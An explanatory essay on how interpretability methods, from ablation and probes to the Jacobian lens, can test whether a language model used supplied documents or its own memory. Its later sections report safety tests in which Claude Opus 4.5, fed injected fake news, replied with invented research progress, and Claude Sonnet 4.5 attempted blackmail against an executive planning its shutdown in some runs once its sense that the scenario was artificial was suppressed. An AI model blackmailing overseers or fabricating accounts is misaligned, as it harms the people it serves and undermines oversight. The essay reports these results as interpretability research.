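# What interpretability can and cannot show about whether an AI model used outside evidence

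## How outside information reaches a language model, and ways of looking inside

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next word well. This training also stores many facts in the weights. Researchers call what a model can recall from its weights alone its *parametric memory*. Users often give the model additional information, such as a document, search results, or another program's output. This *external context* is supplied when the model is used and normally leaves the weights unchanged.

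Much of the hope for reliable AI rests on giving models outside information. A hospital or law firm would rather have answers based on its own current records than on what a model learned in training, because people can check and correct the records. But putting a record into the input does not guarantee that the answer will depend on it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which language models often ignore the context they receive, which can conflict with what they learned in training. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, is an obvious way to try to check whether a model used the record.

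If someone asks a model for the capital of Germany and supplies a page containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin," the model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. Almost any current model gives the same answer without the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that the output cannot reveal whether the page contributed to the answer. The answer and citation are identical whether the model drew on the page or produced "Berlin" from memory and then attached a page that agreed. The difference matters little here, but it would matter if the page were a patient's latest blood test and the model had simply produced the typical value, which happened to be right this time. "Used the page" can also mean several things, from the page's content being recoverable inside the model to that content having received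 the right weight.

### Getting a page into the model

A standard way to give a language model outside information is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, a search system picks a few passages that seem relevant to the question from a collection of documents and pastes them into the model's input. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) presents RAG as a possible remedy for models' trouble with specialised or little-discussed subjects.

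With a search agent, the model itself writes the search query. Ordinary software runs the query and appends the results to the input, and the model then writes either an answer or another query. A tool call works in much the same way, except that the model writes a request to a calculator, a database or another program. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) names RAG, agents and tool-using models as the systems in which supplied information is especially likely to conflict with the model's memory.

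These arrangements differ little inside the model, because a retrieved passage, a web page and a calculator's result all arrive as text in one long input. Agents add a complication because their input also contains text that the model wrote earlier. A search query such as "Berlin capital of Germany since when" already names Berlin as the capital, so the context contains an answer from the model's memory before the search results arrive.

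A few systems give the model evidence in a form other than text. In parametric RAG, the subject of *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), software converts the retrieved documents into model parameters, so they affect the answer much as the model's own memory does. Checking whether such a system used its evidence would be a different problem.

### From text to the next word

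Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose the input is the page about Berlin followed by the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The software adds markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends, then a tokeniser cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common name may be a single token, while the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea takes four. For each token, the model looks up a *vector*, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It then works only with numbers until it produces the output.

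The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The small model Qwen-2.5-3B, in which Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, traced the recall of facts about countries, has 36 of them. Tencent's Hy4, a large open model from 2026, has 78 and accepts inputs of up to 1,048,576 tokens, according to Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs. In a standard transformer each layer computes two updates at every position in the text and adds them to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling:

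vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

The vector at the top of the stack is therefore the token's original vector plus every update from the layers. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of a transformer exchange information. An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer and one position.

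Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, and at every position a head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream, called the query, key and value. The head scores how well the query at the current position matches the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to average the values, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current position's stream. If a head at the end of the question puts most of its weight on the token "Berlin" in the page, part of what the stream holds at "Berlin" is added to the stream at the end of the question.

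Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that carries information across positions, so Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that any critical information from elsewhere in the text must pass through it. A position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so a page placed before the question goes through every layer without any influence from the question. In very long inputs, attention may also skip most of the text. Raschka lists Hy4 as having a selector that picks 2,048 tokens for attention, and a retrieved passage outside that selection contributes nothing directly at that step.

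The other update comes from the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a large table of trained weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second table and adds the result to the stream. Much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen here.

After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which commonly has between 100,000 and 250,000 tokens. Software picks one token, appends it to the input, and repeats the procedure to get the next one.

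### Where memory and the page run together

A model can produce "Berlin" from information stored in its weights or by copying it from the page. Geva and colleagues traced the first route in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLPs add related information to the vector at the end of the subject's name. When the researchers decoded the vector for "Iron Man" into words, the top results included "Marvel", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the end of the prompt, and later attention heads then extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. For the German question, this route would run from the word "Germany" to the final position. In the second route, an attention head can copy "Berlin" from where it appears on the page.

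Recall and the page both add to the same vector. Suppose recall adds 3 units in favour of "Berlin" and the page adds 2. The later layers receive 5, as they would if recall had added 1 and the page 4. The vector doesn't record where each part came from, and the model can work without that record because it only has to produce the next word. This is why it is hard to confirm that a model used its evidence.

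Each update is a separate term in a sum, so an engineer with full access could record them all as the model runs. But the engineer could not reliably credit the attention updates to the page and the MLP updates to memory, because attention updates can also carry facts from the weights. The word "Germany" appears in both the page and the question, and the MLPs can add stored facts to its representation in either place. A head that fetches something from the page may therefore bring back a fact that came from the weights. Heads can also store facts themselves. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the Qwen models it examined keep a substantial share of their stored facts in early attention layers.

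The effect of an attention head can also change with the input. Li and colleagues ranked the heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, by how much they influenced whether the answer followed a false sentence in the context. When a coherent false paragraph replaced the sentence, two of the top four heads had the opposite effect.

The origin of an answer may still be recoverable. The vectors are long, and material from the page may leave different traces in them than material from memory. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes most retrieval from long inputs to fewer than 5% of attention heads. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) could usually identify the source from the activations when only one source was available. But the design includes no marker of origin, so researchers have to infer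 it and may get it wrong.

Some recent models depart from the single running total. Hy4 keeps four parallel streams, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses attention residuals, which let later layers draw selectively on stored results from earlier ones. Neither design sorts information by origin. Both create extra work for researchers because, as *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out, most interpretability techniques assume one stream.

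### Outputs, written accounts and activations

An investigator can stay outside the model and compare inputs with outputs. Barez and colleagues call this the behavioural approach, which treats the model as a black box and relies on its outputs over a finite set of tests. It works on any model that one can query, including commercial models whose weights are secret. For the Berlin question, one could remove the page or replace it with a false one. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with false context, using prompts that state a falsehood such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for Poland's capital. In such a *knowledge conflict*, the answer "Warsaw" points to memory and "London" to the context. Brink and colleagues object that this method confuses where an answer came from with how the model resolves a contradiction. A model may well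 treat a page that contradicts its memory differently from one that agrees with it.

Another method is to read what the model writes about its own answer, such as a citation or a *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Wallat and colleagues class both as self-explanations when the model generates them together with the answer. They are easy to collect and anyone can read them. But the model produces them by the same next-word procedure as the answer, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the answer.

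Examining a model's activations while it runs requires its weights, so the developer must either publish them or give the investigator access. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's computation piece by piece, takes this approach. Barez and colleagues judge that it supports stronger claims than the other kinds of evidence they compare, but find it resource-intensive and often incomplete. Most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced one particular token, which falls far short of explaining a page of argument.

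### Ablation, patching and probes

*Ablation* means removing or blanking out part of a model or its input to see what changes. For example, a researcher might delete the sentence about Berlin and check whether the probability of "Berlin" falls. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) replace the input tokens one at a time with a blank filler and measure how much the model's score for its answer drops. Geva and colleagues intervened inside the model instead, blocking attention from the last position to the subject of the prompt, layer by layer, to find where information from the subject reached the last position.

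*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on two pages, one naming Berlin and the other Munich, then copy the activation at the city's name from the Munich run into the Berlin run and see whether the answer shifts towards Munich.

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations alone. Brink and colleagues' simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the answer came from memory.

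Ablation and patching alter the model's computation, so a change in the answer is evidence about causes. A probe only reads the model's activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables. Finding "Berlin" with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model used the page, and for this question the probe would probably find "Berlin" even without the page.

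## What it means for a model to take evidence into account

When a model answers a question that was supplied with a document, the claim that it used the document can mean at least five things. Evidence for one of them often does not establish the others.

- *Encoding*: someone can recover the document's relevant content from the model's activations, whether or not the model goes on to use it.
- *Counterfactual dependence*: the answer would have been different, or less probable, if the document had been different or absent.
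- *An identified causal route*: an investigator has found a chain of internal steps through which the document affected the answer.
- *Truthful report*: what the model writes about its use of the document matches what happened when it produced the answer.
- *Right weight*: the document moved the answer as far as its reliability and relevance justify, and no further.

Only the claim about weight needs a standard from outside the model, because it depends on how much trust the document deserves.

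### How the five come apart

Suppose the page about Berlin also gives the city's population. A probe may recover that number from the activations at the end of the question, although the model would answer "Berlin" whatever the number was. The activations encode the population, but the answer doesn't depend on it. A probe can also miss information in the document that does change the answer. That information must leave some trace in the activations, but the trace may take a form the probe's designer did not expect.

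Deleting the document can show that the answer depends on it, but not the route by which the document affects the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's notion of an *active causal route*, which makes the idea of a route exact. A chain from cause to effect is active if the effect still depends on the cause when the intermediate steps on every other chain are held at their actual values. To test this in a model, an investigator would freeze the activations outside the suspected chain, change the document, and check whether the answer changes.

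A causal route can run from a document to a model's answer even when the answer doesn't depend on the document overall. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. Each step depends on the one before, yet the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had rolled. Similarly, a page naming the wrong capital could cause some attention heads to promote the wrong name and others to suppress it, so that the answer stays the same. Mueller expects that dependence between successive steps in a neural network won't extend across the whole chain unless all the information passes through a single bottleneck.

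A model can report that its answer came from its own knowledge when it actually came from a document. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues gave models one-sentence documents such as "The capital of France is Tokyo" and told them to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge. In the runs kept for analysis, the models answered "Tokyo" and, when asked for the source, chose "context" over "knowledge". In two of the models, the researchers then altered the stored attention values for the question and answer, after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. A strong enough alteration changed every report to "knowledge", which was false because the answer had come from the document. This shows that a model's report can change when the source of its answer hasn't, though nobody would make this alteration in ordinary use.

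In the unaltered runs, the report "context" was true, but the weight the model gave the context was badly wrong for a user who wanted to know the capital of France. Similarly, Brink and colleagues found that drawing on the wrong source made their models substantially more likely to make a mistake, but the models still made many mistakes when they drew on the right one.

### With the document, without it, and with a different one

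The philosopher David Lewis held that one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. For processes that involve chance, he required only that its chance would have been much lower. The version with chances suits language models, which assign a probability to every possible answer. Write *q* for the question, *d* for the document and *y* for the answer. The effect of removing the document is then

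removal effect = P(*y* | *q*, *d*) − P(*y* | *q*)

where P(*y* | *q*, *d*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *q* when it has document *d*. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. An investigator can also replace the document with a different one, *d*′:

substitution effect = P(*y* | *q*, *d*) − P(*y* | *q*, *d*′)

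A document that agrees with a model's answer can change the probability of that answer much less than one that contradicts it. In a hypothetical example, a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.90 with no document, 0.95 with a document that agrees, and 0.20 with one that contradicts the answer.

removal effect = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

substitution effect = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75

Removing the document barely changes the probability of the correct answer, but substituting a contradicting one lowers it sharply, which shows that the model is highly sensitive to what the document contains. Part of the difference between the two results is a ceiling effect, since no document could add more than 0.10 to a probability that starts at 0.90. But the difference remains when measured in odds, which have no ceiling. Without a document, the odds of the correct answer are 9 to 1. The agreeing document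 roughly doubles them to 19 to 1, while the contradicting document cuts them to 1 to 4, a 36-fold drop.

Lewis later considered what happens when a cause is altered rather than removed, partly because removal fails as a test when a second cause would produce the same effect. In one of his examples, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. They obey the senior officer, but they would have advanced on the sergeant's order if the major had stayed silent, so removing the major's order changes nothing. Changing it to "Retreat!" changes what the soldiers do, while changing the sergeant's order has no effect. Substituting a document applies the same idea to a model, and in the invented example the document appears to play the major's role.

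One weakness of the comparison is that a contradicting document is a large alteration and may set off processes in the model that an agreeing document does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation raises the same problem for Lewis's theory, which needs some measure of which alterations are too distant to count. For example, if the sergeant had shouted a different order before the major spoke, the soldiers would have obeyed the sergeant.

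Two different models could produce all three probabilities in the example, so we cannot tell them apart by removing the document or substituting another. One copies its answer from the document when there is one, though less consistently when the document is wrong. The other recalls an answer first, compares it with the document and switches only if they disagree, so when the document agrees, its answer comes from memory.

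### When the document agrees with memory

The hardest case is when the model's memory and the document agree, because either would be enough to produce the answer. Philosophers have studied cases like this for decades, and *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) follows Lewis in distinguishing two kinds. In *overdetermination*, two causes that would each have been enough play equal roles, as when two vandals' rocks hit a window at the same instant. In *preemption*, only one of the two produces the effect, as when a second assassin doesn't fire because he sees the first one shoot.

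Overdetermination and preemption could both happen inside a model. If recall adds 3 units to "Berlin" and the page adds 2, as before, and the strongest rival answer has 1, either contribution alone is enough for "Berlin" to win, so the answer is overdetermined. In a case of preemption, a match between the question and the page might suppress recall, which would return if someone removed the page. Mueller points to known cases of preemption in language models, such as "backup" attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the heads that normally do a job.

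Strict overdetermination may be rare, however. Mueller notes that causes in a neural network usually add together, so removing one tends to cause a measurable drop. As of 2024, nobody had shown a group of components in a large language model whose simultaneous effects were fully redundant. In the invented example, the drop of 0.05 when the document is removed shows that the document affected the probability, but the copying model and the comparing model would both produce this drop.

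Philosophers disagree about whether two rocks that break a window together each cause the break or cause it only as a pair. Schaffer argues that each throw is a cause, because either throw explains the broken window, either thrower deserves blame, and throwing either rock harder would have broken the window more forcefully. D. H. Mellor disagreed, because neither throw raises the probability of a break that the other has already made certain. Schaffer replies that a cause can lower the probability of its effect. For example, a vandal with a weak arm might throw first, which stops a stronger vandal from throwing, and break the window, even though it would have been more likely to break if the stronger vandal had thrown. Similarly, if a model with excellent recall copies an answer from a badly scanned page instead of relying on memory, the page may make the correct answer less probable even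 though it supplied that answer. The removal effect is then negative.

Schaffer also discusses an example from the philosopher Louis Loeb that closely resembles a model given a document that agrees with its memory. A man recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it to him. Loeb and Schaffer both conclude that the man still remembered it. By the same reasoning, a model that recalls "Berlin" while also copying it from the document has used both its memory and the document.

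The dispute affects what a score for a document should measure. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) separates the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. To know which passages repeated material from training, the researchers fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity documents. They then tested four methods that score how much a passage contributes to an answer. Scores from the three methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards after the fine-tuning. When the researchers adapted the methods to sort passages into those the model had trained on and those it had not, the best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

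Trinh and colleagues treat the lower scores as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. That is right if the score is supposed to measure support, but a score that measures how much difference the passage made should fall once the model knows the fact. A user who sees a low score can't tell whether the passage was irrelevant or repeated what the model already knew.

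Hitchcock's theory has a looser test for overdetermination, which allows the steps outside the route to take values they did not actually have. An investigator would apply it by switching off recall and checking whether the answer then depends on the page. But switching off recall might start the copying, as with the backup heads. A positive result would show that the page could have produced the answer alone. The investigator would still have to check that the copying was already happening in the original run.

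Brink and colleagues' probes give some reason for optimism, because they learned to identify sources without training on conflicts between document and memory. Identifying the source is harder in a single case where document and memory agree. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares models' internal states when the context comes from their training data and when it does not. It cautions that this comparison shows only aggregate differences, not whether any individual answer came from context or memory.

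An experiment by Afendulev and colleagues had the same limit. Their models answered "Paris" whether the document named Paris as the capital of France or was about something else, but reported "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second. When the researchers copied the stored state for the question and answer from one run to the other, the report always matched the run the state came from. The experiment could not show whether the state registered that a supporting document was present, that the model used it, or both.

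What models write with context also commonly agrees with what they write without it. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) compared what models wrote about five topics without any context with what they wrote when given the longest context in the experiment, and found high consistency between the two.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

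Philosophers study a similar problem in people. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, and Barry because he hopes it is true. Barry has just as good a reason as Anna but doesn't hold his belief for that reason. Anna's belief is connected to her results by the *basing relation*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as holding between a reason and a belief exactly when the person holds the belief for that reason. Like Barry, a model that answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees has support for its answer but didn't base the answer on it.

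The most common view is that basing is causal, so Anna's belief is based on her results only if they produce or sustain it. Vahid (2009) reports in *The Problem of the Basing Relation* that some version of this theory is widely believed to be true, but that there is disagreement over its main difficulty, which is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Sylvia, is startled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it isn't evidence that their leg hurts.

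A document can affect an answer in a similarly irrelevant way. Wallat and colleagues imagine several pages for the question about Germany's capital, including one that praises Berlin's nightlife. That page might make "Berlin" more probable simply by containing the word. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and causally affected it, which excludes the nightlife page. But a page that says Berlin is the capital could meet both conditions even if it affected the answer only by repeating the city's name. To rule that out, an investigator would have to show that the effect depended on the sentence's meaning, for instance by changing the sentence to "The capital of Germany is not Berlin", which keeps the name.

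Philosophers have proposed several repairs to the causal theory. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes Sylvia's case but also excludes the early steps of an ordinary chain of reasoning. This would be a severe restriction for a model with dozens of layers, where a document affects the answer mostly through intermediate steps. John Turri requires that the way the reason causes the belief show one of the person's cognitive habits, such as a regular way of drawing inferences. Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person takes the reason to support it.

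Other philosophers deny that a reason has to cause a belief. Their best-known case, from Keith Lehrer, is a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. A card reading convinces the lawyer that the client did not commit the eighth, and the lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves it. The lawyer recognises that the argument is sound, but the crimes are so horrible that only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because a belief that comes solely from the cards seems unjustified, whatever arguments the lawyer also has.

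Some who side with Lehrer hold a *doxastic* theory, on which believing that something is a good reason can be enough to base a belief on it. Critics object that young children seem to believe things for reasons without having any concept of evidence. Keith Korcz accepts either a suitable cause or a suitable belief about the reason. Marshall Swain loosens the causal requirement, so that a reason can count if it would have caused the belief in the absence of the actual cause. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also summarises a dispositional account, on which a person bases a belief on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. This account is close to the removal test and has the same problem when reasons agree, since a person with two sufficient reasons may keep the belief after losing either.

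These theories are about people's beliefs, and a model's answer may not express a belief at all, but the choice between them still affects what we should check for. On a doxastic theory, a model that represented the page as good support for its answer might count as basing the answer on the page even if the page had no effect on it. A hospital that corrects a record needs the model's answers to change accordingly, so the causal theories suit its purpose better. Those theories still face the unsolved problem of causes that work in the wrong way, and the problem applies to models too.

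### Three cases that test the definitions

Suppose a model is asked about a patient and given a blood test that belongs to someone else. The model should disregard the test. If it does, removing the test will not change the answer, but the same would be true if the model had never processed the test. An investigator can distinguish these cases by changing the name on the test to the patient's own. If the answer changes, the name was making a difference. A probe that finds the name mismatch in the activations would add some evidence that the model processed the test and rejected it. Under Korcz's theory, a rejected reason is not a basis for a belief, so a model can take a document into account without basing its answer on it.

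A model may also follow a document only because the prompt instructs it to, as in the experiment with Tokyo. The activations encode the document, the answer depends on it, and a report of "context" is true. Whether the model gives the document the right weight depends on the task. "Tokyo" is the right answer if the user wants to know what the document contains, but the wrong one if the user wants to know about France. On Ye's theory, the answer would not rest on the document as evidence, because the document affected the answer through the instruction and not because the model took the document to support it. An investigator can test this by keeping the document and removing the instruction. If the model returns to "Paris", both the document and the instruction were needed to produce "Tokyo". Following documents in this way is useful to the system's operator only as long as the documents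 are correct.

In the last case the document changes the wording of an answer but leaves the conclusion alone. A model asked about a medicine might switch to the brand name that a leaflet uses and still recommend the same dose. The result of the removal test then depends on what counts as the answer. The exact sentence may have been very improbable without the leaflet, which gives a large removal effect. To measure the effect on the dose, an investigator should add up the probabilities of all the sentences that recommend it:

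P(conclusion | *q*, *d*) = sum of P(*y* | *q*, *d*) over every wording *y* that expresses the conclusion

If this total is the same with and without the leaflet, the recommendation did not depend on it. Lewis made a similar point about a man who takes poison on a full stomach and therefore dies more slowly. If any change in the manner of a death made it a different death, the man's dinner would count as a cause of his death. A model's answers often vary in wording, so a test based on the exact text would wrongly count documents as causes of many conclusions.

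## Reading the evidence in a model's internal state

Of the five claims, encoding is the easiest to test, because an investigator only has to recover the document's content from the model's activations. Researchers used to have to decide in advance what to look for. Newer methods turn an activation into a list of words or a paragraph of English, and sometimes reveal things that nobody thought to look for. But a model can answer without using the information that these methods recover, and some of the descriptions are partly invented.

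### Probes and the logit lens

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. To check how a model handled a patient's record, a researcher would need a separate probe for each item, such as the blood test or the medication, and a set of labelled examples to train each one.

The *logit lens* needs no labelled examples. A model normally converts only its final vector into a score for each token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer. If "Berlin" already scores highly halfway through the layers, the model is probably heading towards that answer. The method works only if the earlier layer represents words in the same way as the final one, which is roughly true of late layers but not of earlier ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried it on a prompt for which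 the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in lower ones. A later variant, the *tuned lens*, trains a separate conversion for each layer to match the model's final prediction. On the same prompt, it ranked "red" first from a little over a third of the way through the layers, which hid the intermediate step of identifying Mars.

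### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an alternative by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how activations at each layer affect the words the model later produces.

Suppose someone slightly increases one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, so a table of rates is enough to describe it. Mathematicians call this table a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier activation does. The researchers computed Jacobians for a thousand passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

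J_ℓ = average, over passages and over positions *t* and *t*′ ≥ *t*, of ∂h_final,*t*′ / ∂h_ℓ,*t*

Here h_ℓ,*t* is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and h_final,*t*′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average is a single table for each layer, and the same table then serves for any activation at that layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ first translates the activation into the terms of the final layer, and "norm" rescales the result. W_U, the model's own output matrix, then gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

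The averaging is necessary because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. In Gurnee and colleagues' prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the spider representation also raises the score of "8". In a passage about garden pests, it would raise the scores of other words. Over many passages, these particular effects should largely cancel out, leaving the representation's tendency to produce the word "spider". In the researchers' tests, ten passages were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the logit and tuned lenses.

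On the prompt about legs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers replaced the activation's spider component with an ant component and left the rest alone. The answer changed from "8" to "6". The lens readout identified what to swap, but only the swap showed that the model was using it. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

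*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the lens favours features that change slowly, behave similarly across contexts and strongly affect the output. If a model uses a document in a way specific to one prompt, the average may not show it.

### Search results that the model took for an attack

One of Anthropic's safety tests illustrates what the lens can add. An automated tester told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The tester returned fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model left these out of its reply and instead described progress in interpretability that it had made up.

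As with the blood test that belonged to another patient, nobody could tell from the reply alone whether the model had overlooked the results or rejected them. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at a position inside the fabricated results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". A *prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material to manipulate a model that reads it. The model seems to have processed the results and classified them as an attack.

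The lens provides good evidence that the model took the search results into account, but weaker evidence about why the reply left them out. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model omitted the results because it had recognised the injection, but they report only readouts for this case. One could test their conclusion by removing the components for "fake" and "injection" and seeing whether the model then discussed the results. The model's suspicion also didn't make its reply truthful, since the reply replaced one set of false news with another.

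The researchers did run a removal test in a different scenario, in which an AI assistant finds material that it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Components for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with those components in place, and in 13 with them removed. This suggests that recognising the scenario as artificial had made the model less likely to attempt blackmail. But removing the components also made the model much less likely to write in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Leaving that out could have affected what it did next, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the internal recognition.

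### One fact in two forms

A fact can appear in the lens's readout without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in a language that the text never named, followed by various questions. They then exchanged the component for the passage's language with that for another language throughout the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

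| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

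After the swap, the model named the swapped-in language and reasoned from it, but it could still write Spanish and notice a French sentence. This pattern held across eight passages. Yet the name of the language appeared in the readouts at similar rates in every kind of task, so an investigator who saw only the readouts could not have told which answers depended on it.

In another experiment, the model used information that was missing from the readout. It had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires some record of how long each line is. It broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When the model was asked how many characters the line contained, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

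Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that the lens can read the *J-space*. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They also split the model's representations of individual concepts into a J-space part, typically 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. When the model had to think of an item in some category and name it, swapping in another item's J-space part put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder.

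A model can hold the same fact in two forms, one that it can report and reason with and another that serves more routine processing. A probe may detect either form. If a probe recovers a patient's potassium level from the activations, the level may be present only in a form that the model doesn't use to choose a treatment.

If a document's content is missing from the J-space, that doesn't show that the model ignored the document. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active J-space components at every position across a band of layers. With the heaviest suppression, the model's accuracy on questions that needed an intermediate step fell almost to zero, and its summaries and translations became much worse. But it could still classify the sentiment of a text and pick out the answer to a question from a passage it had been given. A model may therefore be able to copy a figure from a record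 without relying much on the J-space. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the researchers did not suppress words that the model was already likely to output next, which would often have included the answer.

### What the lens misses

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so its output is limited to concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. The details that matter most in a document, such as surnames, dates and doses, often take several tokens, as Pietro Mennea's name does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method by deriving a direction for each phrase in a set of candidates and comparing it with the activation.

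A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together. If a record says that a patient's potassium is high and sodium is low, a readout containing "potassium", "sodium", "high" and "low" would fit the reverse equally well. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space contains this kind of structure, called role-filler binding. Interventions on the J-space gave no sign that the models used it to work out which thing had which role. The study included checks that did detect causal effects where they existed, which makes it less likely that the method was too weak. If the result holds generally, the J-space can show that a model has registered the contents of a record but not whether it has matched each value to the right test.

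The readout also does not identify where a concept came from. "Berlin" would appear in the list whether the model had copied it from the page or recalled it. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

Some of the noise comes from the averaging. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), most of the useful signal lies in a small share of the position pairs being averaged. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, mostly discarding those that produce poor readouts. It also traces effects back through the network differently and filters out spurious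 words. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. It is still one fixed table per layer that produces a list of words, so better readouts would not by themselves show where a word came from or whether the answer depended on it.

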